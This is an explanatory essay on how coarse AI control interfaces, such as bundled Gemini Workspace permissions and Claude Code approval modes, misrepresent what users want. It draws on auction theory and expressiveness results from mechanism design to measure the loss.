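# How coarse control interfaces distort what people tell AI systems they want

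## What makes a control too coarse?

People tell AI systems what they want through a *control interface*, which is made up of settings, approval prompts, text boxes and feedback buttons. Designers often offer fewer separate choices than users would make if they could. For example, one switch may give an assistant access to both a person's calendar and their private messages, and one mode may let a coding agent both edit and delete files. *Bundling* means making a single setting decide several matters on which a person might want different answers. A control that bundles is *coarse*, and it may have no setting that matches what a person wants. The system still records whatever setting the person ends up with, which can be a poor description of what they want.

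A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions it should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. It distinguishes them from people whose interests the model should weigh but whose instructions it need not follow, such as the other side in a negotiation. Principals do not all steer the model through the same interface. For example, an operator can write standing instructions that the user never sees.

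### The channels

The most familiar channel is the permission, which grants or withholds access to some data or some kind of action. A person can set one in advance as a *standing rule* that applies to all later actions of that kind. They can also answer a *runtime prompt*, a request for approval that appears while an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks) is working. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software developers using both. Before the work starts, they write down what they expect in instruction files and notes kept with the code. They then have to judge specific actions as the requests come in.

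A single mode sets many permissions at once. In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In acceptEdits mode, it edits files in the working directory without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation, this mode also allows several file commands in that directory, including `mv`, which moves files, and `rm`, which deletes them. A developer who is happy to review edits afterwards but wants to approve deletions first has to add a separate rule. Another mode, auto, has a second AI model handle approvals, and also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. A developer may be tired of approving commands but still want the agent to ask when a request is unclear.

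Presets that set an AI system's manner are coarse in much the same way. A user who picks a named style also gets a set of habits, which can affect more than the name suggests. For example, Claude Code's "Proactive" output style goes beyond style by making the agent act more autonomously.

Written instructions can also be too coarse. A sentence can say almost anything, but a short one can cover cases its writer didn't intend. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss current weather conditions, even if a customer asks. The airline probably wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays, but the instruction as written also covers a passenger who only wants to know whether it is raining at their destination.

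Feedback buttons, which people use after the system has acted, are the coarsest of these controls. A thumbs-down is a single rating of an answer's facts, tone and length together.

### A bundled permission in a current product

Users of Google's Gemini assistant can connect it to their data in other Google services. Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists "Google Workspace" as one connection, which includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep, Tasks, Chat and Meet. Users connect or disconnect all of these services together. Someone who only wants help finding a free afternoon also has to give Gemini access to their email and chats.

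The connection also bundles several purposes into one permission. Google uses connected data to personalise answers, carry out tasks, and improve its services for everyone, which includes training generative AI models. If the Keep Activity setting is on, Google trains on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from the inbox and calendar while answering, though not directly on the inbox or calendar themselves. But Gemini cannot connect to Workspace while Keep Activity is off, as Google explains on another help page, so a person who wants help with their calendar has to accept the setting that allows the training. The permission also covers any data the connected services hold in the future.

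Gemini does offer one finer control, which lets users turn personalisation off for a single chat. This doesn't help someone who wants to decide separately about their calendar and their messages. Such separate controls are technically possible, since Google already lets administrators of a different product choose which Workspace services feed its AI features, according to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*.

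### Counting what a person can state

A *policy* states what the AI should do in each situation it may meet. "Read my calendar but never my messages" is a small part of one. *Expressiveness* is the number of different policies a principal can bring about through an interface, and *granularity* is how finely the interface separates decisions. Finer granularity usually brings greater expressiveness, which grows quickly because *n* separate yes-or-no decisions allow 2ⁿ policies. The ten Workspace services on Google's list would allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies if each had its own switch. A single connection switch allows only two of these, access to everything or access to nothing. IronClaw, an agent system that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) uses as an example of coarse control, has four permissions for the tools it runs, which allow sixteen policies if each is a yes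 or no.

People's wishes also come with conditions, which further multiply the number of policies they might want. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a product that blocks passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. This rule fails customers who book through a specialist travel service, as well as those who never want their passport details shared with anyone. A rule that the maker fixes for everybody is the coarsest control, because users can't choose any other policy.

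Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions and found that the formats vary widely in what they let users express. Some offer a fixed list of options, such as "always", "once" and "never". Others let the user build rules within a set structure, and one accepts whole programs. Six take permissions in ordinary language, so people aren't limited to a fixed list and don't have to learn a rule-writing notation. Michael and Roesner still put ordinary language near the bottom of their scale of user control, presumably because something has to turn the sentence into a rule, and the user may not see how.

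A control is too coarse when it leaves out policies that somebody wants. Leaving out a large number of policies is not enough by itself, because they may all be ones nobody needs, such as a separate setting for Tuesday's appointments.

### Two permissions and one switch

Suppose an assistant can read a person's calendar and their private messages, if given permission. Granting each permission is worth +2 to the person if they are glad to have the help, or −1 if the intrusion outweighs the help. Withholding it is worth 0. The values +2 and −1 are equally likely, and the value of one permission is independent of the value of the other. A single switch grants both permissions or neither. People know what each permission is worth to them, and they turn the switch on if the two values add up to more than zero.

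That makes four kinds of people, each a quarter of the population.

| Value of calendar access | Value of message access | Value of "on" | Choice | Unwanted permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | +4 | On | None |
| +2 | −1 | +1 | On | Messages |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | On | Calendar |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | Off | None |

Three of the four kinds turn the switch on, and for two of those three it grants a permission they do not want.

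Everyone in the table has chosen correctly between on and off. For the person who likes the calendar help but dislikes having their messages read, on is worth 1 and off is worth 0, so on is the better choice. They would do better with separate switches for the two features, and one can calculate by how much. The record is the same for all three kinds of people, and a system that takes "on" as approval of everything behind the switch will be wrong about most of the people who chose it.

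The direction of the distortion depends on how much users value a permission they want and how much they dislike one they don't. If a welcome permission is worth +1 and an unwelcome one −2, a switch that controls both is worth −1 to users who want only one of them. They turn it off and go without a permission they want. If everyone who wanted one permission also wanted the other, a single switch would be enough. Whether a control is too coarse therefore depends on how often its users would answer differently for the permissions it bundles.

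Gmail users face a similar choice. Turning off the "smart features" setting stops Gemini's unprompted summaries of a user's mail, as Ellis (2026) explains in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*. It also stops Gmail sorting messages into Primary, Social and Promotions tabs, which it did long before Gemini existed, and removes suggested text, quick replies and the cards that show travel and parcel details. A user who dislikes the summaries but relies on the tabs may well leave the setting on. Google could not tell that user from one who likes the summaries by looking at the setting alone.

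### Coarseness, reporting error and inference

A recorded choice can misstate what a person wants for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix. One is coarseness, which means the interface offers no way to state the wish. Another is *reporting error*, a difference between what a person states and what they could have stated correctly in the same interface. With two switches, the calendar-and-messages user can state their wish, but they may still misread a label and flip the wrong one.

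In *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2016) distinguished preferences that a format cannot express from preferences that people can express but may report inaccurately. Business students in their experiment had to tell a computer which courses they wanted. They could give each course a value of up to 100 and add a bonus or penalty for taking two particular courses together. A student who valued having at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday could not state that preference, however careful they were.

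The remaining cause is faulty inference. The system can draw the wrong conclusion even when the person had the right options and used them correctly. In an example from Anthropic, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to pick from, and a model that supplies exactly one has read the request too literally. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines a less obvious case, in which a robot learns what a person values from their choices but is mistaken about what else they could have chosen. Coarse controls can lead to this mistake. For example, a system might infer that a user who chose "on" preferred it to "calendar only", when "calendar only" was never offered.

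All three problems can affect the same setting, and the setting alone doesn't show which ones do. Adding a second switch doesn't help a user who misunderstands the labels. Clearer labels would help that user, but they can't supply a missing option. Adding switches also won't stop a system from misinterpreting correct answers.

### The effort of finer controls

Adding a switch helps in the two-permission example, but it isn't always the cure, because each switch is one more thing to think about. *Elicitation burden* is the time and attention a person spends stating preferences, and it tends to grow as controls become finer. Replacing one connection to ten services with a switch for each service turns one decision into ten, or twenty if users also want to separate reading from writing. With runtime prompts, the burden has no fixed size because it grows with the amount of work the agent does.

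Users can make coarse choices even when an interface offers fine controls. Michael and Roesner note, citing earlier research on permissions, that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Products also provide shortcuts. Google says that a user first setting up Gemini's connections can tap "Choose apps" and go through them, or tap "Connect all". In Claude Code, a prompt about one command can include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing it approves the command and switches the rest of the session to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions that the user would otherwise have judged.

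Other people will leave a long page of settings unchanged. The system then has only the designer's guess about what they want, and two switches left at their defaults can misrepresent someone's wishes as badly as one switch they thought about.

Economists ran into the same difficulty in mechanism design, the study of rules that turn people's stated preferences into outcomes such as who wins an auction. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (2011) describes how narrowing what participants can say often lowers the total value they could, in theory, achieve together, but can also steer them away from bad outcomes that a richer format would allow.

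## What do auctions show about limiting what people can say?

Economists have studied this tradeoff most closely in auctions, where the bid form corresponds to the control interface. Bidders state their wishes in money, which makes the loss from a restricted form measurable. If a bidder who values an item at $6 wins it because of the restriction, when another bidder values it at $10, the restriction has cost $4. An outcome is *efficient* if it distributes the items so that their total value to the people who receive them is as high as possible, and economists measure a format's loss by comparing its outcome with the efficient one.

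Bidders in a large auction can't report what every combination of items is worth to them. A combination may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, so a complete report needs a price for each one, and *m* items form 2ᵐ − 1 combinations. Milgrom (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design*, gave the example of a US government auction of 1,132 radio licences, in which a full report would contain about 2¹¹³² numbers (a count with 341 digits).

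Bidders therefore have to use shorthand. A *bidding language* is the format in which an auction lets them state what they would pay for items or combinations of items. In *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*, Nisan (2000) wanted such a language to be expressive, so that bidders can state any set of values, and the important ones briefly. Nisan also wanted it to be simple enough for people to understand and for the auctioneer to work out who has won. Nisan expected these two aims to conflict.

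### Separate bids and the exposure problem

The simplest auction format takes a separate bid on each item. Suppose a phone company needs two licences, A and B, which are worth $10 million to it together and nothing apart. One rival values A at $2 million, and another values B at $6 million. The company doesn't know this and bids $5 million on each. It wins A, loses B, and pays $5 million for a licence it can't use.

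The licences also produce less total value than they could have. They now produce $6 million, all of it from B. They would have produced $10 million if the company had won both, or $8 million if each rival had won one. A company that foresees this risk may bid low or stay away, which also wastes the extra value of the pair.

This is the *exposure problem*, the risk of paying more for part of a set than that part is worth. A single bid of $10 million for the pair removes the risk, because the company then gets both licences or neither. A traveller who lets an AI agent book flights and hotels can face a similar problem. With a separate permission for each, the traveller can't tell the agent to buy the flight only if it can also get the room. So even a separate control for every item can leave someone unable to express the policy they want.

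The auctioneer could instead bundle the items in advance. *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) points out that bidders may not want the auctioneer's packages, and that different bidders may want different ones. Even so, selling fixed packages sometimes works better than selling items separately. In 1995–96 the US government sold a block of mobile-phone spectrum as almost 500 regional licences, many of which were worth more together. The paper cites an estimate by Fox and Bajari that efficiency would have been 48% higher if the government had given four large regional licences to the bidders who valued them most. It suggests that bids on freely chosen packages would probably have done better still.

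How much value fixed packages lose depends heavily on which items are grouped together. A proof in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* covers cases like the following. An auctioneer sorts 100 items into ten lots of ten, and each of ten bidders wants a different item. Every bidder can be satisfied if the wanted items are all in different lots, but only one can if they are all in the same lot. The bid form is equally long either way, but the first division produces ten times as much value.

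### OR bids and XOR bids

Package bids let bidders choose which items to group together. Each bid specifies a set of items and a price, and the auction format needs a rule for how one person's bids combine.

Under the OR rule, the auctioneer may accept any number of a person's bids, as long as no item appears in two of them. Bidders can't express their values accurately under this rule when items are *substitutes*, meaning they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Someone who wants one T-shirt, and would pay $10 for either the red or the green, cannot enter both bids without also offering $20 for both shirts. Entering only one bid hides that the other colour would do. Nisan showed that OR bids can represent every set of values without substitutes, and no others.

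Under the XOR rule, the auctioneer may accept at most one bid from each person, so the T-shirt buyer can safely enter both bids. XOR bids can represent any set of values, since a bidder can list every combination with its price.

XOR bids can express any preference over combinations of items, but they are impractical for bidders who have to list every combination. Suppose a bidder would pay $1 for each item, however many they win. With OR bids, they enter one bid per item, or *m* bids for *m* items. With XOR bids, only one bid can win, so they need a separate bid for every combination. For three items that means seven bids instead of three, and for twenty items it means 1,048,575 instead of twenty.

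Mixing the two rules helps with some preferences but fails with others. Suppose 20 red and 20 blue items are for sale, and a bidder values each item at $1 but can only use one colour. If the bidder can submit a choice between OR lists, this preference takes 40 bids, split between a list of reds and a list of blues. If the bidder must instead submit XOR lists whose results are added together, the same preference takes about two million bids. Nisan also found preferences that take far fewer bids in the second format than in the first.

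The most powerful of the formats Nisan analysed uses OR bids plus made-up "phantom" items. A bidder who adds the same phantom item to two bids can't win both, because there is only one of it. This format can express anything that nested OR and XOR bids can, at similar length. But some wishes that take one sentence in English still require a huge number of bids. If any ten of twenty items are worth $1 million to a bidder, and fewer are worth nothing, the bidder would have to enter at least 184,756 bids.

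Nisan considered letting bidders submit small computer programs as bids. A short program could express any reasonable set of values, but Nisan saw no hope of an auctioneer finding a reasonable allocation from such bids. They shift effort from the bidder to whoever must interpret the bid. AI permission systems that accept programs or ordinary sentences shift effort in a similar way.

### One extra bid in search advertising

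A format can work well without letting people express every preference. In *Methodology for Designing Reasonably Expressive Mechanisms with Application to Ad Auctions*, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm (2009) asked how much of a limited format's losses a single added distinction could recover.

Search engines auction the ad positions on their results pages. In the generalised second-price auction, which Google, Yahoo! and Microsoft used at the time, an advertiser enters one bid for a keyword, and positions are assigned roughly from the highest bid at the top to the lowest at the bottom. One bid is enough if everybody prefers higher positions. Brand advertisers do, but value advertisers, who care about immediate sales, often prefer the middle of the page, because people who click there are more likely to buy. A value advertiser cannot ask for the second position rather than the first. A high bid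 may put it at the top and a low one at the bottom, depending on what its rivals bid.

Benisch and colleagues compared this with a format that takes two bids, one for a "premium" position at the top and one for all the others. They simulated the advertisers using published industry figures. Each auction had four advertisers, each usually equally likely to be a brand or a value advertiser. The top advertisement drew clicks from 10% of searches and the fourth from 5.74%. On average, one click in ten led to a sale, each click cost the advertiser $1 to serve, and a sale was worth between $35 and $150. Sales clustered around a favourite position, near the top for brand advertisers and near the middle for value advertisers. Each result is an average over 50 random cases.

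They then searched for the bids that would produce the most total value, assuming each advertiser knew its own type but not its rivals'. The result is an upper limit on efficiency, so any remaining loss is due to the format, however well people bid. They also tried a simple strategy in which advertisers bid what the top position was worth to them and, in the two-bid format, also bid what the best of the other positions was worth.

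| Simulated case | One bid | Two bids |
|---|---|---|
| Sales bring low profits, best possible bidding | Below 70% | Nearly 100% |
| Sales bring high profits, best possible bidding | About 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Value advertisers prefer the exact middle, best possible bidding | At most 85% | Over 95% |
| Value advertisers prefer the exact middle, simple bidding | Below 75% | About 85% |

The percentages are shares of the greatest total value any allocation could produce. The loss is probably worst when profits are low, because an advertisement in the wrong position then earns little or even loses money.

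Benisch and colleagues also varied which position the value advertisers liked best. The single bid did better when they wanted to be near the top, like the brand advertisers. It also did better when they wanted to be near the bottom, even though their wishes then differed most from those of the brand advertisers, because someone who wants the bottom position can bid low. A single scale can therefore work for people with very different wishes if it sorts them correctly. It works poorly for people who want something in the middle and can't tell where the middle will be.

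These results come from simulations, and Benisch and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. They chose both the extra bid and the population that used it, and the bid separates exactly the position on which brand and value advertisers disagree. An extra bid that separated the third position from the fourth, for example, might have recovered much less. They also used a more general theorem on expressiveness to prove that the one-bid format can lose almost all the available value for some populations.

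### Richer bids in real markets

Large companies have used much richer formats to choose suppliers. *Expressiveness in Mechanisms and its Relation to Efficiency* (Sandholm, 2008) describes more than 500 such auctions run by CombineNet, which Sandholm founded in 2000. They covered over $40 billion of purchases and, by Sandholm's account, saved over $5 billion. In one, Procter & Gamble bought in-store displays. Some suppliers offered only cardboard, printing or transport, while others offered finished displays. The auction found the cheapest combination that met Procter & Gamble's requirements.

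The savings are weak evidence that expressive bidding itself lowered costs. Sandholm was describing the company's own product, and nobody ran the same purchases with simpler bids for comparison. Some of the savings may have come from simply holding a competitive electronic auction.

Sandholm found plain package bidding "much too impoverished" for practical use, even though XOR packages can in theory state any set of values. Suppliers wanted to offer volume discounts or set limits on what they could deliver. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues give the example of a haulier that offers up to ten vehicles on one route and up to twenty on another, at $5,000 each, provided the two numbers are within 50% of each other and total no more than fifteen. The haulier can say this in one bid, whereas a list of packages would need an entry for each acceptable combination.

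Package bids disappointed in road haulage, too. Caplice and others, cited by Palacios-Huerta and colleagues, found that hauliers submitted few package bids, partly because a good set took a long time to put together, and that shippers rarely accepted them. In spectrum auctions that let bidders add packages in a final round, regulators have always capped the number of packages. How much a bidding format can express in theory is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is. Hauliers needed a short way to state a common kind of preference, which a complete list of combinations didn't provide.

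### When fewer bids help the seller

So far, the only reason to restrict bids has been that richer bids take more effort. Milgrom gave another reason, which is that allowing extra bids can give bidders new ways to act against the seller. The argument uses a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of bids in which no bidder could do better by changing only their own.

Suppose two advertisers compete for two positions. Advertiser A values the top position at $10 and the second at $5, and advertiser B values them at $8 and $4. They can bid on each position separately, and the winner of a position pays the next-highest bid for it. A bids $10 for the top position only, and B bids $4 for the second only. Each wins a position and pays nothing because there is no competing bid. B has no reason to switch, since taking the top position from A would mean paying $10 for something B values at $8. This assignment has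 the highest total value, but the seller earns nothing.

A single bid for both positions rules out the zero-revenue outcome, which is the worst equilibrium for the seller. B has to bid something to get the second position, and the same bid counts against A at the top, so A has to pay. The restriction matters more if bidding takes even a little effort. With separate bids, B then has no reason to bid on a position it expects to lose, and the zero-revenue outcome becomes the only equilibrium.

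A restriction might also create bad equilibria by removing the bids that would have given a bidder reason to deviate from them. Milgrom (2010), in *Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions*, gave a condition that rules this out. When everyone else uses the restricted form, a bidder must still be able to get practically any result that an unrestricted bid could get. The one-bid search auction meets this condition. If each rival has entered one bid, an advertiser can take any position by bidding between the right two rival bids, and it pays the same price as it would have with a more elaborate bid.

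That only works if the advertiser knows roughly what its rivals will bid. The value advertisers in the simulations didn't know this, so a single bid served them badly. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* traces the disagreement to this difference. Milgrom assumes that bidders know each other's values, while Benisch and colleagues drop that assumption but largely ignore the bad equilibria that richer formats can allow.

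*Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* also examines Milgrom's argument when bidders know only their own values. In that case, the one-bid auction has an efficient way of bidding that nobody would regret, whatever their rivals' values, only if there are at most two bidders or a single position for sale. Gomes and Sweeney had shown that the auction can meet a weaker standard, under which bidders need to do well only on average, if click rates fall steeply enough down the page. The paper concludes that simplification is "not very useful" in search auctions when bidders don't know their rivals' values.

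Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2013), in *Expressiveness and Robustness of First-Price Position Auctions*, then looked for a format that has an efficient equilibrium whether or not bidders know each other's values, and whose revenue never falls below a standard benchmark in any efficient equilibrium. They considered three payment rules, each with a single bid per bidder and with a separate bid for each position. Under the first rule, winners pay the next-highest bid. Under the second, they pay the loss their presence causes the other bidders. Both rules can leave the seller with nothing when bids are separate, and with very little compared to the benchmark when each bidder submits only one. Under the third rule, winners pay what they bid. This meets both requirements when there is a bid for each position, but with a single bid the auction may have no equilibrium when bidders know each other's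 values.

Advertisers in this model use separate bids for each position to bid strategically, not to describe what they want. Each advertiser's values are a single number multiplied by position weights that everybody knows, so one number is enough to describe them. But advertisers who pay their own bid will bid less than their true value. When values are known, there is an equilibrium in which each advertiser bids the same dollar amount below its value for every position, and one bid multiplied by fixed weights generally can't reproduce those bids.

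### Rivals and AI controls

Milgrom's argument applies only when rivals respond to each other and their responses can hurt someone, such as a seller. Neither condition usually holds when a person sets up their own assistant. If the calendar and the private messages have separate switches, no competitor can exploit the second switch, and there is no seller to protect. Milgrom's argument therefore doesn't justify combining the switches, though a designer may still prefer one because two take more effort or cause more mistakes.

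The argument carries over better when one AI system serves several principals who want the same limited resource. For example, Google has used auctions with package bids to divide cloud computing among its own product groups, according to Palacios-Huerta and colleagues. An AI agent doing this job would have to account for teams that use detailed requests to get more than their share, or that quietly agree not to compete with each other. It might do better with a cruder request form. Dütting and colleagues' results suggest that the agent's designer should first find out how much the teams know about each other's needs, and consider changing what a request costs before limiting how detailed it can be.

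## How can the loss from a coarse control be measured?

The search-advertising simulations measured the value of one extra bid in one kind of auction. A year earlier, *A Theory of Expressiveness in Mechanisms* (Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm, 2008) had presented a general theory of how much loss a restricted format can cause. The theory applies to all mechanisms, not only auctions. With some changes, it also gives a way to measure the loss that a coarse control causes for the user of an AI system.

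### Why the number of sliders is the wrong measure

Counting the numbers people enter in a form doesn't measure its expressiveness, so a page with ten sliders isn't necessarily more expressive than a page with one. Proposition 1 in the paper shows that for any mechanism in which people report several numbers, there is another that produces the same outcomes from a single number.

The number of sliders on a form doesn't limit what the form can express, because one number can encode several. For example, alternating the digits of two slider positions, 0.27 and 0.84, gives 0.2874. Anyone who knows the rule can recover both positions, so one very precise slider could replace any number of sliders, although nobody would want to use it.

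Counting possible settings can also make a form look more expressive than it is. Suppose a settings page has ten switches, but the system denies all access if any switch is off. The page has 1,024 possible settings but only two possible results.

### Impact vectors

Benisch and colleagues therefore counted the different effects that a participant can have on the outcome. These effects depend on what the other participants do, which depends on their *types*, or private information, such as how much they value an item. An *impact vector* lists the outcomes that one report would lead to, with one entry for each combination of types the others might have.

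Suppose a florist and two rivals compete for three advertising positions. Each enters one bid, and the highest bidder gets the top position. The rivals are either both keen and bid $4 and $8, or both lukewarm and bid $1 and $3. The florist has to bid without knowing which.

| Florist's bid | Position if rivals are keen | Position if rivals are lukewarm |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1 | Bottom | Bottom |
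| $1 to $3 | Bottom | Middle |
| $3 to $4 | Bottom | Top |
| $4 to $8 | Middle | Top |
| Above $8 | Top | Top |

Each row gives one impact vector. Three positions and two cases make nine conceivable vectors, but the florist can bring about only five of them. A florist who wants the middle position in both cases cannot get it with any bid.

A participant can *distinguish* among a set of impact vectors if they can bring about each one while the others' strategies stay the same. This condition matters because the vectors available to the florist depend on how the rivals bid. If the rivals bid $2 and $6 whether they were keen or not, a bid of $4 would win the middle position in both cases. But the florist could then bring about only three vectors, each with the same position in both cases. No strategies for the rivals would make "middle in both cases" available together with all five vectors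 in the table.

The *maximum impact dimension* is the size of the largest set of impact vectors that a participant can distinguish among, whatever strategies the others use. For the florist it is five, because the two rivals enter two bids in each of two cases, and a single number can beat anywhere from none to all four of those bids.

### What the dimension says about efficiency

This count can be connected to efficiency through a best case in which all participants choose their reports to maximize total expected value, though each knows only their own type. No equilibrium can do better, so this case gives an upper bound on the expected efficiency of any equilibrium.

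Suppose one participant can distinguish among at most *d* impact vectors, and the designer chooses the best mechanism within that limit. Benisch and colleagues proved that the bound strictly increases each time *d* goes up by one, until *d* is large enough for full efficiency. Below that point, some types have to share a vector even though the best outcomes for them differ. An extra vector lets the designer serve at least one of these types better without making the rest worse off.

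They also proved that, in some settings, a small increase in expressiveness raises the bound by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen when nearly all the value depends on the one missing vector.

The theorems compare the best possible mechanism at each level of expressiveness. A real form with more options can still be worse than a well-designed form with fewer.

The bound also applies only to the best equilibrium. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* acknowledges that Benisch and colleagues identify a particular design in which one equilibrium reaches the bound, but their theory doesn't rule out bad equilibria like the one in Milgrom's example.

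Another limit, which matters more for settings pages, is that the theory assumes reports take no effort and contain no mistakes. Under that assumption, extra expressiveness can never lower the bound. The theory can therefore be used to measure the loss from a missing option, but not to judge whether adding the option is worth the extra effort and mistakes.

### From many bidders to one principal

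Benisch and colleagues wrote about several participants whose interests may conflict. The following version adapts their work to one principal and one AI system, and is not a result from their paper.

A principal choosing a setting doesn't know which situations the AI will meet, just as a bidder doesn't know the other bidders' types. If those situations take the place of the other bidders' types, an impact vector lists what the AI will do in each situation, which makes it a policy. The maximum impact dimension is then the number of different policies the principal can bring about, which is the expressiveness of the interface. This number depends on the AI interpreting each setting consistently, rather than on other people's strategies.

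For the calendar-and-messages assistant, two situations are enough to measure the loss, one where a task calls for the calendar and one where it calls for the messages. The assistant can read or not read in each, so there are four possible policies. With a single switch, the user can express only two of them.

Benisch, Kelley and Sadeh applied these ideas to individual people's privacy settings. They tracked the locations of 30 people for a week and asked them each day which groups they would have been willing to share those locations with. Most had fairly complex preferences, and more expressive settings served them significantly better.

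With only one principal, there are no rivals and so no bad equilibria to worry about. A person who understands the settings picks the best one available and gets what it offers. *Expressiveness loss* is the value that is still missing, because the best policy an interface can state is worse than the policy the person wants. Let V(π) be the value of policy π to a person, averaged over the situations the AI may meet and weighted by how often each arises. Then:

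Expressiveness loss = E[ max V(π) over all policies − max V(π) over the policies the interface can state ]

E is the average over the people who use the interface. The loss is never negative, because the policies people can state through the interface are a subset of all policies. It is zero if everyone can state a policy that is at least as good for them as any other.

### The loss in the two-permission example

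In the earlier example, each permission is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1. With separate switches, people grant only the permissions worth +2, so each switch is worth 1 on average and the two together are worth 2. With one switch, the four equally common kinds of people get 4, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 1.5. The expressiveness loss is 0.5, or 25% of the value of separate switches. It falls entirely on the half of users who want only one permission, each of whom loses 1.

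Bundling a third permission increases the loss. One person in eight wants all three permissions and gets 6 from turning the switch on. Three in eight want two of them and get 3. The rest get nothing, because the unwanted permissions cancel out or outweigh the wanted ones. The average is 1.875, compared with 3 for separate switches, so the loss is 37.5%.

| Permissions bundled | Value with separate switches | Value with one switch | Value if always on | Loss with one switch |
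|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.88 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.5 | 40.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.37 | 5 | 46.3% |

The loss approaches 50% as the bundle grows. With many permissions, nearly everyone wants about half of them. Each wanted permission is worth +2 and each unwanted one −1, so nearly everyone turns the switch on. They then get an average of 0.5 per permission, whereas separate switches would give them 1.

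The "always on" column shows what users would get if the maker granted every permission and offered no choice. The switch adds half as much to that as separate choices could when there are two permissions, but only 7% as much when there are ten. Users of a large bundle can still choose, but their choice hardly affects how well the product serves them.

These percentages depend heavily on the made-up values. If a welcome permission is worth +1 and an unwelcome one −2, most people leave a bundled switch off. The loss is then 50% with two permissions and 93% with ten, and it approaches 100% as more are added.

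The loss also depends on how often users want one permission without the other. With values of +2 and −1 again, if half of all users still welcome each permission but only one in ten wants just one of them, the loss from a single switch falls from 25% to 5%. In this example, the percentage loss is always half the percentage of users who would set the two switches differently.

### Adding one policy at a time

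An interface could also offer one or three of the four policies. The best interface with one policy grants both permissions and is worth 1 on average. The best with two is worth 1.5, the best with three is worth 1.75, and all four are worth 2. The value rises at every step, as in the theorem.

The rise depends on which policies the interface offers. Adding "calendar only" to an on/off switch raises the average from 1.5 to 1.75. An interface with "off", "calendar only" and "messages only" also has three policies, but it averages 1.5, the same as the on/off switch, because people who want both permissions can't have them.

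A different population shows how much value one more policy can add. Suppose half of an assistant's users value calendar access at +*x* and message access at −*x*, and the other half value them the opposite way. Any single policy set for everyone is worth 0 on average. Letting each user choose between "calendar only" and "messages only" is worth *x* to every user, and *x* can be arbitrarily large. An on/off switch also offers two policies, but it is worth nothing to these users because on and off are both worth 0 to each of them.

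### What the calculation needs

A percentage loss depends on what counts as zero. If the assistant is worth 10 to everyone even without either permission, the full value in the two-permission example is 12, and the same loss of 0.5 is only about 4% of it. A company comparing two products should therefore use absolute losses, or at least measure both products from the same starting point.

Calculating the loss also requires data on how much people value each permission separately, which a record of how they set a single switch can't provide. In the two-permission example, 75% of users turn the switch on and the loss is 25%. If 75% of users wanted both permissions and 25% wanted neither, the same share would turn it on, but there would be no loss. The maker has to ask people about each permission, or give some of them separate switches and record their choices.

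### When a few levels are enough

Several results in economics, however, seem to suggest that the loss is small, because they show that very coarse choices can capture most of the available value. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2007) studies the sale of a single item when each bidder can send only one of *k* messages.

In the simplest case, an auction has two bidders, Alice and Bob. Each values the item between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and can answer only yes or no. Alice says yes if her value is above 1/3, and Bob says yes if his is above 2/3. Alice gets the item if she says yes and Bob says no, and otherwise Bob gets it. The winner's value is 0.648 on average. It would be 0.667 if the item always went to the person who valued it more, and 0.5 if the auctioneer gave it away at random. Two yes-or-no answers therefore achieve 97%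 of the possible value, or 89% of the possible gain over a random choice.

Different cut-offs help because the auctioneer learns more from them than from asking Alice and Bob the same question. If the auction has to treat the two alike, the best possible result is 0.625.

With *k* messages each, the loss in this case is exactly 1/(6(2*k* − 1)²). Going from two messages to four cuts it from 0.0185 to 0.0034. More generally, Blumrosen and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of bidders, the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/*k*², so ten times as many messages cut it to roughly a hundredth. Each message covers a range of values, and the auctioneer can make a mistake only when the leading bidders fall in the same range or in overlapping ones. With more messages, such mistakes are less frequent, and each one loses less because the bidders' values are closer together.

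That rate holds when bidders' values are independent and the designer knows how they are distributed. If the designer doesn't know the distribution, or if the values may be related in any way, the best general guarantee is a loss proportional to 1/*k*, so ten times as many messages cut it only to a tenth.

Similar results come from the study of *priority service*, in which customers pay for their place in the order of supply during a shortage. An electricity company could use it instead of rolling blackouts, which cut people off however badly they need power. The ideal scheme would give each customer their own place in the order, but one with a few classes would be easier to run. *Priority Service* (Chao and Wilson, 1987) reports that several classes are enough for most of the gains. *Efficient and Competitive Rationing* (Wilson, 1989) found that priority service can achieve most of the efficiency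 of a market with constantly changing prices, provided that customers' preferences are stable. In Wilson's model, where total demand is known and supply is uncertain, the loss from using *n* classes shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*² as *n* grows.

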